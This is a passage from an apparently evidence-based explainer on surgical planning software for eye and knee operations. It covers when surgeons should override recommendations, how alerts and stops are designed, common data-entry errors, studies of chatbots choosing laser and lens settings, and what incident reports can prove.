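An override can help much more when the surgeon has information that is missing from the software's inputs. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose grouping cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart and checking whether experts can. A laser eye clinic could take previously treated eyes with the same predicted result and check whether those the surgeon had worried about had worse outcomes.

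The best-measured example in eye surgery is the result in the patient's other eye. Cataract surgeons often operate on the two eyes at different times, so they may know how far the first eye's result was from its prediction before choosing the second lens. *Using the First-Eye Back-Calculated Effective Lens Position to Improve Refractive Outcome* (Mechleb, Debellemanière and colleagues, 2022) tested correcting the second eye's prediction for this error, using the records of 1,500 patients in Paris. With the widely used Barrett Universal II formula, 84% of second eyes were within 0.50 D of the prediction without the correction and 91% with it. The share of eyes with errors of more than 0.75 D fell from 4.9% to 2.2%.

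When planning the second eye, the surgeon should correct for only part of the first eye's prediction error. Leffler, Wilkes and colleagues (2011), in *Postoperative Refraction in the Second Eye Having Cataract Surgery*, found that correcting for all of it increased the second eye's average error from 0.52 D to 0.57 D, while correcting for half reduced it to 0.50 D. Some of the first eye's error comes from measurement and healing that the second eye will not share. Mechleb's team found that the best share to correct for was between 53% and 65%, depending on the formula. If the formula predicted −0.12 D for the first eye and it finished at −0.75 D, the error was −0.63 D. Using a share of 60%, the surgeon should expect the second eye to finish about 0.38 D more short-sighted than the formula predicts.

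Even a good correction makes the prediction worse for some patients. With the Barrett formula, the correction improved the prediction by more than 0.12 D in 34% of patients, but worsened it by 0.12 to 0.50 D in 14% and by more than 0.50 D in 0.6%. The benefit seemed to disappear when a patient's eyes differed by more than 0.5 mm in length or about 0.75 D in corneal power. These limits are approximate because Mechleb and colleagues read them off a graph.

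Programs differ in what they take into account, but the following information is often missing. For an eye, it includes:

- the result of the same operation in the other eye
- recent contact-lens wear, which can temporarily change the shape of the cornea
- a prescription that is still changing, or inconsistent answers during the eye test
- earlier laser surgery, which makes standard lens formulas unreliable
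- a wish to stay slightly short-sighted in order to read without glasses

For a knee, it includes:

- looseness or tightness that the surgeon feels when moving the joint
- soft bone, an old fracture or metal left from an earlier operation
- stiffness in the hip, ankle or spine that affects how the patient stands
- activities that matter to the patient, such as kneeling
- the patient's ability to complete rehabilitation

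The surgeon also needs to know what the software has already included, to avoid counting it twice. For example, if a surgeon reduces a recommendation from Park and colleagues' SMILE model because their own cases tend to overcorrect, they may be repeating an adjustment the model has already made for them. The screen should therefore list each input and its value, and show which inputs are missing.

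Outside surgery, Ribers and Ullrich (2024), in *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, measured the value of information that doctors have and a model lacks. Danish family doctors decided whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urine infection about three days before the laboratory result arrived. A model with 1,557 inputs from national records predicted which patients had bacteria in their urine, but it lacked the patients' symptoms and the results of tests done at the clinic. Replacing the doctors with the model did not improve prescribing.

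The best policy followed the model when the predicted risk was low or high and left the middle cases to the doctors. It would have cut unnecessary prescriptions by 20.3% without treating fewer infected patients. The doctors' advantage was largest where they used on-the-spot tests most, which suggests that it came from information rather than generally better judgement. These results are calculated from past records and assume that doctors would comply with the policy.

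### Hill-RBF and eyes that are out of bounds

Hill-RBF addresses a different reason to override, which is that the software has seen too few similar patients. Stopyra, Cooke and Grzybowski (2024), in *A Review of Intraocular Lens Power Calculation Formulas Based on Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a refined form of interpolation, meaning that it estimates the result for a new eye from known results in other eyes. RBF stands for radial basis function. The general form of such a method is:

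prediction = w₁φ(d₁) + w₂φ(d₂) + w₃φ(d₃) + …

Each d is the distance between the new eye's measurements and one reference point. The function φ usually shrinks as the distance grows, so nearby points count most. The computer sets the weights, w, to fit the known results. Version 3.0 of Hill-RBF, released in 2020, uses data from more than 30,000 eyes. Its inputs are the eye's length, corneal power, front-chamber depth, lens thickness, corneal width and corneal thickness, and the patient's sex.

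These data include thousands of eyes with ordinary length and corneal power, but may include almost none similar to an extremely long eye with an unusual cornea. In that case, the formula would be extrapolating. Hill-RBF checks for this and flags the eye as out of bounds. Stopyra and colleagues report that it gives no prediction for such eyes, but some researchers evidently obtained predictions for flagged eyes from version 2.0, because later analyses include them.

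*The accuracy of intraocular lens power calculation formulas based on artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) is a network meta-analysis, which combines studies that compared different sets of formulas. It covered 12 studies with 2,430 eyes longer than 26 mm. Hill-RBF placed more eyes within 0.25 D of the prediction than SRK/T or Haigis did, but when the analysis included the flagged eyes, it no longer found this advantage. A surgeon who ignores the flag therefore cannot count on Hill-RBF being better than the older formulas, although the result does not prove that the formulas are equally accurate.

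Newer versions flag fewer eyes because they have more data. In a smaller analysis of eyes at least 30 mm long, version 3.0 had an average error 0.38 D lower than Haigis. Zhou and colleagues also found that a written correction for eye length, the Wang–Koch adjustment, made the older formulas' average errors statistically indistinguishable from those of the AI formulas. A surgeon who sees an out-of-bounds flag can therefore reasonably use an older formula with this adjustment instead.

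The absence of a flag is weaker evidence. In the study by Che and colleagues, Version 3.0 gave a prediction for all 87 short eyes, and three of those predictions were off by more than 1.00 D. The check also covers only the measurements entered, so it cannot detect a mistyped value that looks normal.

### Recording a setting before seeing the advice

To keep the surgeon's judgement independent, the software can simply have them record their own setting before it shows its recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their answers before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. They took no longer than the others, but they found the AI less useful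 and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so agreeing with it less often had a drawback as well as a benefit. People can anchor on their own first answer, just as they can on a machine's.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 doctors, also found no clear advantage for either order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored almost nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was statistically clear only after the team excluded doctors who had not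 followed the instructions.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found similar accuracy with the two orders, but the pattern of agreement was the opposite of what Fogliato's team found. Doctors who formed a diagnosis first moved strongly towards the AI afterwards. Only five doctors worked in that order and six in the other, and all the trainees were among the six, so the difference may reflect who took part.

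These studies give little reason to expect that recording a setting before seeing the software's recommendation will make results more accurate on average. It is still worth doing in surgery because it gives the clinic a number to compare with the recommendation. A surgeon who has written down −6.60 D will notice at once if the software recommends −5.10 D, but one who sees −5.10 D first may find reasons to accept it.

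The software must calculate its own figure before it receives the surgeon's. Everett and colleagues found signs that a language model had copied from doctors' answers despite instructions to analyse each case independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) deals with the same problem. An ordinary nomogram avoids it as long as the surgeon's planned figure is not one of the inputs.

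### Showing a second answer

When a clinic replaces a written rule, it can show the old rule's answer beside the new recommendation. The two Chengdu rules described earlier, for example, would differ by 0.20 D for a patient needing 5.00 D of correction. Surgeons who see both answers every day will learn that a gap of that size is normal and one of 1.00 D is not. They can also check the old rule's answer by hand.

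No trial seems to have tested this display. Its main risk is that surgeons will choose whichever answer is closer to what they already wanted. It also doesn't catch errors in the prescription, because both rules would use the same wrong number.

A second machine-learning or optical formula has the same weakness if it uses the same measurements, and it takes extra time. Staff may also introduce errors if they have to retype the measurements into another calculator. For ordinary eyes, averaging formulas gains very little, as the results for Hill-RBF and SRK/T show.

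A second formula can help more when the standard one is known to be less accurate. *Accuracy of intraocular lens power calculation formulae after laser refractive surgery* pooled studies of cataract patients who had earlier had laser surgery for short sight. Averaging several formulas from an American surgical society's calculator put 62% of eyes within 0.50 D, compared with 46% for a single formula, Haigis-L. A formula that used a detailed scan of the cornea reached 65% on its own. The three-point difference means little because the groups contained different eyes, but one formula with better information seems to have done about as well as an average of several. An independent second check needs a separate measurement, not just another calculation.

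### Limits, ranges and reasons

Software can also interrupt the surgeon. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which the user can usually dismiss by acknowledging it, from a hard stop, which blocks the action or requires a significant step first, such as calling an expert. A hard stop suits settings that cannot be right for any patient, such as the negative cutting depths in five of the Peking knee plans, or a laser entry with the wrong sign.

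Hard stops are more dangerous when they block a setting that is merely unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert, close to a hard stop, that caused clinically important delays in treatment. A patient who needs an unusual lens could face a similar delay if only an administrator can lift the limit and that administrator is absent.

Soft stops cause fewer delays, but clinicians learn to dismiss them. The same review cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large hospital system with more than 53,000 interruptive alerts a month, which took up about 71 hours of staff time. With the illustrative figures above, even if nobody had made a mistake, a warning at 0.50 D would appear for about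 four eyes in 100, and one at 0.25 D for about 30. A surgeon who sees the warning for nearly a third of eyes will probably stop reading it.

In another design, the clinician sets a range and the software recommends part of it. *Optimizing Real-Time Oxytocin Administration to Prevent Postpartum Hemorrhage* (Zhu, Qiu and Zhou, 2026) proposes this for oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions in labour and helps prevent heavy bleeding. The doctor chooses an acceptable range of doses and a point that divides it in two. The software recommends the upper or lower part, and the doctor picks a dose within it. A laser surgeon could similarly allow −6.20 to −6.60 D, divided at −6.40 D.

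This design keeps the software from recommending anything the surgeon considers unsafe. But if the surgeon's range is wrong, the software cannot recommend the right setting, and if the range is narrow, it has almost no settings to choose from. The oxytocin system's estimated benefit, a fall in average blood loss from 321 ml to between 115 and 150 ml, comes from past records, not a trial.

Finally, the software can ask for a reason when the surgeon departs far from the recommendation. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts recommending blood-pressure treatment. They most often said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, all of which could be sensible. Doctors who accepted the alert's pre-ticked order signed it only about a third of the time, so a click on "accept" was a poor record of the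 final decision.

Giving a reason for an override takes time, and surgeons who are asked too often will pick the first item on the menu. A clinic could ask only when the surgeon departs from the recommended setting by more than 0.50 D, and offer a short list of reasons that includes "input was wrong" and "result in other eye", with space for a note. The answers would also help the hospital review its overrides later.

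### Does following usual practice improve results?

The most direct surgical evidence on departures from usual practice comes from operations to improve walking, mostly in children with cerebral palsy. In *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)*, Schwartz and Georgiadis (2025) used 7,546 assessments of 2,090 patients at one centre in Minnesota. They trained a model to imitate the centre's surgical decisions by estimating the probability, p, that the surgeons would perform each of 12 operations on a given leg. The surgeons had not always followed their usual pattern, so Schwartz and Georgiadis treated the departures as a natural experiment.

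They scored each leg on how closely its treatment matched usual practice. Each operation that surgeons performed added (2p − 1)² to the score, where p was the operation's probability, or subtracted that amount if p was below 0.5. An operation with a probability of 0.9 therefore added 0.64, and one with a probability of 0.3 subtracted 0.16. Operations that surgeons did not perform counted as zero.

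Legs with a total score of 4 improved by about 10 points on the Gait Deviation Index, a measure of how far a walking pattern is from normal. Those with a score of −2 hardly improved. Lengthening the calf muscle also worked well in legs where it was a usual choice, but made no difference or made things worse where it was not.

These results suggest that surgeons should have a specific reason for departing from usual practice, but the results probably exaggerate the benefit of following it. Each operation can add at most 1 to the score, so a leg can reach 4 only if it had at least four operations. Such legs may have had more severe problems and more room to improve. Surgeons also departed from usual practice for reasons that the model did not include. Schwartz and Georgiadis mention the patient's goals, the family's experience of earlier treatment and the patient's ability to take part in rehabilitation.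 The score also doesn't count any harm from leaving out an operation that the patient needed.

The researchers' own simulations suggest that strictly following usual practice for an operation that cuts and rotates the thigh bone would have led to more surgery without significantly better walking. Under a second policy, surgeons would operate only when the surgery was usual for that leg and a separate model predicted a gain of at least 7.5 points. This would have reduced the share of legs operated on from 26% to 15% and raised the average improvement in treated legs from 6 points to 12. Those gains are the model's predictions, and nobody has confirmed them in patients.

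Planning software for other operations could follow the same approach and show the surgeon both how common a setting is and what result it is likely to produce. An unusual setting with a poor predicted result is worth rechecking, but one with a good predicted result may be better than the clinic's usual choice. No similar study of departures seems to exist for SMILE or knee replacement.

### One eye, step by step

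For example, a 25-year-old might have a prescription of −6.00 D in the right eye and no astigmatism. The clinic's old rule adds 10%, and its new software predicts outcomes with a typical error of 0.35 D.

1. The surgeon compares the software's inputs with the original measurements, checking the patient's name, the eye, the minus sign and the prescription. The patient has left out contact lenses for as long as the clinic requires, and a repeat measurement agrees with the first.
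2. The surgeon confirms that the software covers this laser and this operation and that the eye is within bounds. If the eye were out of bounds, the surgeon would set the recommendation aside and use the written rule or reconsider the operation.
3. Before seeing the recommendation, the surgeon records −6.60 D, the old rule's answer.
4. The software recommends −6.35 D. A gap of 0.25 D is ordinary, so there is no sign of a gross error. If the gap were more than 0.50 D, the surgeon would return to the first step and look for a mistake.
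5. The surgeon considers what the software did not receive. If there were nothing to add, the surgeon would enter −6.35 D. The weighted average, about −6.40 D, would make no difference that the patient could notice.
6. In this case, the patient's left eye had the same operation three months ago at the software's recommended setting. It finished at +0.40 D instead of zero, so the laser overcorrected it. The two eyes have similar measurements. If half of that miss carries over, the right eye needs 0.20 D less correction, which gives −6.15 D. The figure of one half comes from lens implants, so the clinic should have checked it against its own SMILE patients before using it.
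7. The surgeon enters −6.15 D and records the left eye's result as the reason. A colleague reads the number back from the laser's screen.
8. Three months later, the clinic measures the right eye. One result proves little when the typical error is 0.35 D, so the clinic judges the adjustment by its results in many patients.

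## How can these systems be used incorrectly?

Even an accurate system can recommend a harmful setting if someone uses it in a situation it wasn't built or tested for. The mistake can be in the type of patient, the surgeon or machine, the measurements or other numbers typed in, the stage of treatment or the choice of tool. In the published series of laser errors, most of the mistakes were in the numbers. A better model doesn't prevent those, because it still calculates from whatever prescription someone enters.

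### The wrong type of patient

The best-known error is using a standard lens formula on an eye that has had laser surgery for short sight. The surgery flattens the front of the cornea and leaves the back almost unchanged, but standard formulas estimate the power of the whole cornea from its front surface. Each measurement can still fall within the normal range, so an out-of-bounds check may not flag the eye. Someone has to enter the patient's surgical history, and the software needs a field for it.

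Measurement errors in unusual eyes do not always change the calculated lens power much. *Effect of Implantable Collamer Lens on Anterior Segment Measurement* examined eyes with a thin lens implanted in front of the natural one. The IOLMaster 700, a common measuring machine, could record the front of the implant as the front of the natural lens, which distorted its readings of depth and thickness. Yet the cataract lens power calculated with the Barrett Universal II formula hardly changed, averaging 12.54 D before the implant and 12.61 D after. This result applies only to that formula, since another might give the distorted readings more weight.

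Surgeons often use the Implantable Collamer Lens outside the terms of its approval, which is called off-label use. In *Adverse events associated with Implantable Collamer Lens*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed 25,001 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration and found that off-label use made up around 20% of the device-related issues. This figure doesn't measure how common off-label use is across all operations, and surgeons may have good reasons for it. But if software for sizing the lens were trained only on approved uses, its recommendations for off-label patients would be extrapolations.

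### The wrong surgeon or machine

Park's SMILE model adjusts for which surgeon is operating, so a new colleague who logs in as one of the two original surgeons will get settings that suit that surgeon's technique.

Surgeons can easily miss that a model was fitted to results from a different laser than the one they are using. On the VISUMAX 500, an older SMILE machine, surgeons centre the treatment and correct for rotation of the eye by hand. *Comparison of early visual outcomes after SMILE* reports that inaccuracy in either step can leave astigmatism undercorrected. A model fitted to that laser's results would therefore learn to add some astigmatism correction, which would cause overcorrection on a laser that lines up the eye more accurately.

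The constant A in a lens formula also depends on the measuring equipment, as *How to conduct a refractive outcome audit to improve biometry* explains. An ultrasound probe that touches the eye presses on the cornea and makes the eye seem shorter. If this takes 0.2 mm off the measured length, the SRK formula adds 0.5 D to the lens power, and the patient ends up short-sighted unless the constant allows for the probe.

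### The wrong numbers

The trade publication Ophthalmology Times describes a review by Davé and colleagues of laser errors in 15 American patients. Three cases involved the wrong patient. In 11 others, someone entered a wrong value: the sphere in four cases, the cylinder in two, the axis in three, the axis sign in one and a decimal point in one. The remaining case was a retreatment planned from the wrong prescription. Healio (2006) reports Davé's account of one mix-up, in which the surgeon called a patient named Carlos "José" several times. The patient thought it was a joke and didn't correct the surgeon until one eye had been treated.

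In Davé's cases, wrong axes caused mild to moderate errors that a second laser treatment corrected. Large mistakes in sphere or cylinder caused severe overcorrection, which is much harder to repair because a laser cannot put tissue back.

Eye News' *Errors in refractive surgery* summarises another series, with 22 errors in 18 patients. Half came from converting between the two ways of writing astigmatism. The eye described earlier, with a sphere of −2.50 D and a cylinder of −1.50 D at 63 degrees, can also be written as a sphere of −4.00 D and a cylinder of +1.50 D at 153 degrees. To convert, staff add the cylinder to the sphere, reverse the cylinder's sign and turn the axis by 90 degrees. If they forget to turn the axis, they enter the astigmatism correction at right angles to where it should be. For this reason, the eye surgeon Brint prefers to keep every record in the minus-cylinder form.

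A short formula gives the damage from a wrong axis. Astigmatism repeats every 180 degrees, so optical calculations double its angle and draw it as an arrow whose length is the amount of astigmatism, C. The correction is a second arrow of the same length. An axis error of θ opens an angle of 2θ between the two arrows, and the distance between their tips is the astigmatism left in the eye:

leftover astigmatism = 2C·sin(θ)

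For an eye with 1 D of astigmatism, an axis error of 10 degrees leaves 0.35 D. With an error of 30 degrees, the full 1 D remains and the treatment has only moved its axis. The 90-degree error caused by the botched conversion doubles the astigmatism to 2 D.

The spherical equivalent does not change, because the error adds as much focus in one direction as it removes in the other. A clinic that audits only the spherical equivalent would count all these eyes as successes.

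Contact Lens Spectrum's *Contact Lens Case Reports* describes a 46-year-old man with 3.75 D of astigmatism at 10 degrees who had LASIK, in which the surgeon lifts a flap of cornea and reshapes the tissue beneath. Afterward, his unaided vision in the treated eye was only 20/400. His clinicians suspected that someone had typed an axis of 100 instead of 010. For that error, the formula predicts 7.50 D of leftover astigmatism at 10 degrees, and they measured 5.50 D at 7 degrees. The direction fits the suspected typing error, although the laser evidently corrected less astigmatism than planned. His remaining sphere was +2.75 D, so his spherical equivalent was zero.

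Laser treatment at the wrong axis can sometimes be corrected. *Case report of a uniocular topography guided laser-assisted keratomileusis enhancement* (Ahooja, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) describes a 23-year-old whose left eye was treated at the wrong axis after a manual entry error. A second treatment, guided by a map of the cornea, removed the remaining refractive error.

Staff can also enter correct numbers from the wrong eye. *Investigation into the insertion of an incorrect intraocular lens* (2018), by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, reconstructs one such case. An 86-year-old woman was having cataract surgery on her left eye, and the surgeon picked a lens from the list for her right. The software blocked four attempts to save the choice because the surgeon had recorded the operation as left-sided, but it did so without showing why. The surgeon assumed there was a technical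 fault and typed in the lens power by hand.

The target on the screen was zero, but the consent form listed −0.25 D. A nurse noticed the difference and questioned it twice. The surgeon judged it too small to matter and went ahead. The nurse remained uneasy and asked another consultant, whose questions led the surgeon to discover the mistake after the operation. The patient's vision was satisfactory, and she needed no further surgery on that eye.

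Sometimes the measurement itself is wrong. In *Refractive surprise after cataract surgery secondary to smeared optics*, dirt on the optics of a measuring machine made both of a patient's eyes appear abnormally long. The clinicians doubted the readings, but repeating them on the same machine gave the same result, so they needed a different instrument to check them.

### The wrong stage

The retreatment in Davé's series went wrong because someone used the patient's prescription from before the first operation. Suppose the first treatment leaves a −6.00 D eye at −0.75 D. Even if the laser and the arithmetic are both working properly, a retreatment planned from the old prescription removes another 6.00 D and leaves the eye far-sighted by 5.25 D.

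Double adjustment is a smaller error that is easier to miss. Under the Beijing rule as printed, the surgeon enters −5.58 D for a −6.00 D eye. If a technician types −5.58 D into a box meant for the measured prescription, the software applies the rule again:

predicted error = 0.259 + 0.113 × (−5.58) = −0.37 D

second adjusted setting = −5.58 + 0.37 = −5.21 D

If the rule is right, the patient ends up 0.37 D short-sighted. If the surgeon has also misread the rule's sign and reached −6.42 D on the first pass, the error is in the opposite direction. A second pass gives about −6.89 D, which is 0.47 D more than the first and about 1.3 D more than the rule's correct answer. With the common rule of adding 10%, adjusting twice changes −6.00 D to −6.60 D and then to −7.26 D, an excess of 0.66 D.

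A miss of 0.37 D is about the size of an ordinary healing error, so one patient's result would not reveal the mistake. If staff made the same mistake with every patient, the clinic's average result would shift, and the next update of its nomogram would compensate. Results would then look fine until staff started filling in the box correctly, when the adjusted nomogram would cause errors.

### The wrong tool

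General-purpose chatbots can produce a surgical setting on request, although nobody fitted them to surgical results. ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, ranked their misuse as the top health technology hazard for 2026 (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). In one test, a chatbot wrongly told ECRI that a return electrode, the pad that carries current out of the body during electrosurgery, could go over the shoulder blade, where it could cause a burn. The ranking reflects expert judgement, not a count of injuries. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately left out chatbots designed for health care.

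Surico, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-5–assisted versus expert surgeon refractive planning in smooth incision lenticule keratomileusis (SILK)*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 134 eyes of 67 patients in Taiwan. SILK resembles SMILE but uses another manufacturer's laser. The team gave GPT-5 each eye's prescription, corneal measurements and eye-chart results and told it to reason like an experienced surgeon. Surgeons used their own settings for every operation, so the study measures how closely GPT-5 agreed with them and cannot show what results GPT-5's plans would have produced.

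GPT-5's average cylinder (−0.91 D) was almost the same as the surgeons' (−0.92 D), but its average sphere was weaker (−4.29 D compared with −4.70 D). Leaving someone 0.41 D short-sighted is no safer, although the paper calls the weaker sphere "more conservative". The surgeons had entered 0.89 D more than the average measured sphere, probably to suit this laser, and the inputs listed for GPT-5 include no such adjustment.

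GPT-5's sphere differed from the surgeon's far more in individual eyes than on average. The reported spreads and correlation imply that the difference had a standard deviation of about 1.5 D.

The axis results look worse still, but they need caution. Surico and colleagues report an average difference of 61.9 degrees, with a standard deviation of 50.1. They define the difference so that it always lies between 0 and 90 degrees. With a mean of 61.9 on that scale, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(61.9 × 28.1), or about 42 degrees, so the reported 50.1 is impossible. Even 42 would require every eye to score either 0 or 90. The team may have left some differences unconverted, counting axes of 5 and 175 degrees as 170 degrees apart instead of 10. In that case the true average is lower.

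The paper also reports that 9.0% of GPT-5's axes were within 5 degrees of the surgeon's and 18.0% were within 15 degrees. Random axes would fall within those ranges 5.6% and 16.7% of the time. A result so close to chance is strange because the prescription in the prompt contained an axis that GPT-5 could have copied. A mix-up between the two ways of writing astigmatism or the suspected calculation error could explain part of it. Either way, the axes from this set-up are too inaccurate to use.

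*Retrospective Assessment of LLM Decision-Making for IOL Power Selection in Cataract Surgery* (Uyeda, Zhe and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a later model, GPT-5.2, which chose lens powers for 293 eyes that one surgeon in Utah had already operated on. The task was easier in one respect, because the scans it received included the predictions of established lens formulas.

The team simulated GPT-5.2's results by assuming that each dioptre of lens power changes the patient's prescription by 0.7 D. For example, if the surgeon implanted a 20.0 D lens and the eye finished at −0.20 D, a 19.5 D lens would have left it at about +0.15 D. The approximation is reasonable for small differences, but less reliable for the 5% of eyes in which the two lens choices differed by more than 2.0 D.

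On this basis, GPT-5.2's average error was 0.45 D and the surgeon's was 0.35 D. They chose the same lens in 158 eyes, so the whole difference comes from the other 135, where GPT-5.2's error was about 0.2 D larger on average. GPT-5.2 was within 0.50 D in 72.7% of eyes and the surgeon in 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in large errors was clearer. GPT-5.2's choice would have missed by more than 1.00 D in about 23 eyes (7.8%), compared with about eight (2.7%) for the surgeon's.

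Among the 51 eyes that received lenses to correct astigmatism, GPT-5.2's axis was within 10 degrees of the surgeon's in 85%. Its simulated leftover astigmatism was still higher, at 0.78 D compared with 0.58 D.

Casual use would probably give worse results than these. With early prompts, GPT-5.2 copied the answer of a single formula. The team had to instruct it to review every input, choose only astigmatism powers that the manufacturer sells and avoid mixing measurements from different machines. They also excluded eyes with earlier corneal surgery. A surgeon who types a quick question about such an eye would be working without these instructions and on a kind of eye the study did not test. The study compared GPT-5.2 only with the surgeon, so it does not show whether the chatbot did better than following one of the formulas it was reading.

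OpenAI has released newer models since these tests, and their error rates may be lower. A clinic would have to test the specific model and prompt it planned to use, then test again after changing either.

Using a chatbot only to check a plan also has a weakness. When Uyeda and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about 100 of the eyes three more times, it gave the same lens power in 96% of cases, so asking again will usually repeat a mistake. Showing it the surgeon's plan can make the check less reliable, because of the copying described earlier. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 configurations of language models by giving them a clinician's mistaken reasoning about difficult diagnoses. Fourteen included the correct diagnosis significantly less often after seeing it. GPT-4o's rate fell by about 30 percentage points, while the rates of several models set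 to reason for longer fell little or not at all. Diagnosis differs from choosing a setting, so the effect on surgical plans may be larger or smaller.

### What incident reports can prove

HSIB found 173 reports of wrong lenses in one national database for the 34 months to December 2017. Of these, 131 described no harm and three described permanent harm. More than half of the errors, 94, arose when staff measured the eye or selected the lens. The final check in the operating theatre is poorly suited to catching these errors because it confirms only that the lens in the box is the one the surgeon chose.

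England performed about 396,000 lens operations in 2016–17. At that yearly volume, the 173 reports amount to roughly one in 6,500 operations. The true rate is unknown, and Rokerya's *Wrong intraocular lens events* warns that staff may under-report these incidents. It also summarises an earlier English review in which surgeons had to exchange the lens in 45 cases. For laser surgery, the series in Eye News gives its own estimate of 280 to 400 errors a year, but this rests on a small and biased sample.

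Official counts can also leave out the errors most relevant to planning software. In the year to March 2017, England recorded 21 wrong lenses and 20 wrong knee implants as "never events", its term for serious incidents that existing safeguards should prevent. For the year to March 2026, NHS England (2026) provisionally counted nine wrong lenses and 14 wrong knee implants. The fall in lens cases does not prove progress, because in April 2018 officials narrowed the definition to implants that differ from the one selected. A case no longer counts if software recommends the wrong lens and the surgeon selects and implants it.

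*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reprints a Reuters investigation of TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

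The increase in reports justifies an investigation, but it does not prove that the machine learning hurt anyone. Surgeons may simply have used the system more often, and the reports do not give the number of operations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, may duplicate one another and cannot establish blame on their own.

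The same caution applies to FDA data from 2026 that list 8,844 reports under "Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings". The reports cover every type of medical device, and nobody has validated them. To show that planning software caused an injury, an investigator would need to know the inputs, the recommendation, the setting finally used and what the surgeon would have done without the software. HSIB could trace the wrong lens to its cause because it interviewed the staff and reconstructed what happened on the screen.

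### Designing for foreseeable misuse

Safety engineers use the term foreseeable misuse for mistakes that a designer can predict from ordinary human behaviour. Examples include typing 100 for 010 and reading the wrong column when the operating list is running late. Engineers normally try to change the design so that the mistake cannot happen. If they can't, they add a safeguard that catches it, and they rely on warnings and training only for the remaining risk.

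A warning label is the weakest remedy because it leaves the hazard in place. It works only if the right person reads it, remembers it and acts on it in time with every patient. Manufacturers cannot fix this by adding more warnings, because clinicians dismiss frequent alerts. The manufacturer of the software in the wrong-eye case told HSIB that it had to balance safety against this "alert fatigue".

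For some of the errors described above, a blocking design could look like this:

| Error | What a warning relies on | What a design could do |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted value typed in as the prescription | Staff remembering which number the box needs | Import the measured prescription and lock the box |
| Faulty astigmatism conversion | Staff rechecking the arithmetic | Accept both forms and convert automatically |
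| Lens chosen from the other eye's list | The surgeon noticing the column | Offer only lenses for the eye on the consent form |
| Retreatment planned from an old prescription | Staff checking the date | Reject measurements made before the latest operation |
| Laser on which nobody tested the software | The surgeon reading the manual | Identify the laser and withhold the recommendation |

In the wrong-eye case, the software stopped the surgeon from saving a right-eye lens for a left-eye operation but did not explain why. An unexplained block looks like a fault, so people work around it, and the manual entry box let the surgeon do so. Removing the box would have caused other problems, because surgeons need it for patients whose earlier laser surgery calls for further adjustment. A better design would have explained the block and checked the typed lens against the left-eye list.

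HSIB found that the record systems it saw had not been assessed for usability. An assessment might have exposed this weakness. HSIB recommended such assessments and digital alerts for incorrect lenses, and suggested that hospitals also scan lenses, as they already do with other implants.

Blocking designs also have drawbacks. Surgeons compare a patient's two eyes to spot measurement errors, so software that showed only one eye would prevent this check. It could instead show both eyes while the surgeon reviews the measurements and only one when the surgeon chooses the lens. Automatic transfer prevents typing errors, but if staff open the wrong patient's file, it will still copy the numbers from that file.

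A fresh measurement can catch that mistake. In a method described in Ophthalmology Times, a technician measures the eye with an automatic instrument moments before laser surgery and tapes the printout to the patient's shoulder. The surgeon then compares the printout with the numbers in the laser. This should reveal a wrong patient, a reversed sign or a badly wrong axis, even if the name on the file is wrong. The measurement is too imprecise to reveal a double adjustment of 0.37 D, so the clinic would still need the locked box for that.

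## Which patients do the training data serve badly?

Patients with very short eyes, very long eyes or earlier laser surgery get the least accurate lens predictions. In studies of these groups, 33% to 77% of eyes came within 0.50 D of the prediction, while good results in ordinary eyes exceed 80%. Average differences between women and men, or between patients in different countries, are usually below 0.20 D. Few studies of laser nomograms or joint-planning software give results by patient group.

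### How an average hides a group

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 eyes. In 900, the errors centre on zero. In the other 100, they centre on 0.40 D because those patients share a feature that the software handles wrongly. The errors in each group have a standard deviation of 0.35 D.

About 85% of the larger group and 61% of the smaller one will finish within 0.50 D of target. About four eyes in each group will end up more than 1.00 D from target, so the smaller group, with a tenth of the patients, will have half of the large errors. The clinic's overall results still look acceptable, with 82% within 0.50 D and an average error of only 0.04 D.

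Correcting everyone by the overall average would reduce the smaller group's shift only from 0.40 D to 0.36 D, so the clinic has to look at that group separately. A few eyes are enough if the clinic averages their errors with the plus and minus signs kept. The average of ten eyes has a standard error of 0.11 D, so a shift of 0.40 D would stand out. Comparing the proportions of eyes with errors within 0.50 D would take about 50 eyes in each group.

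### How the data become lopsided

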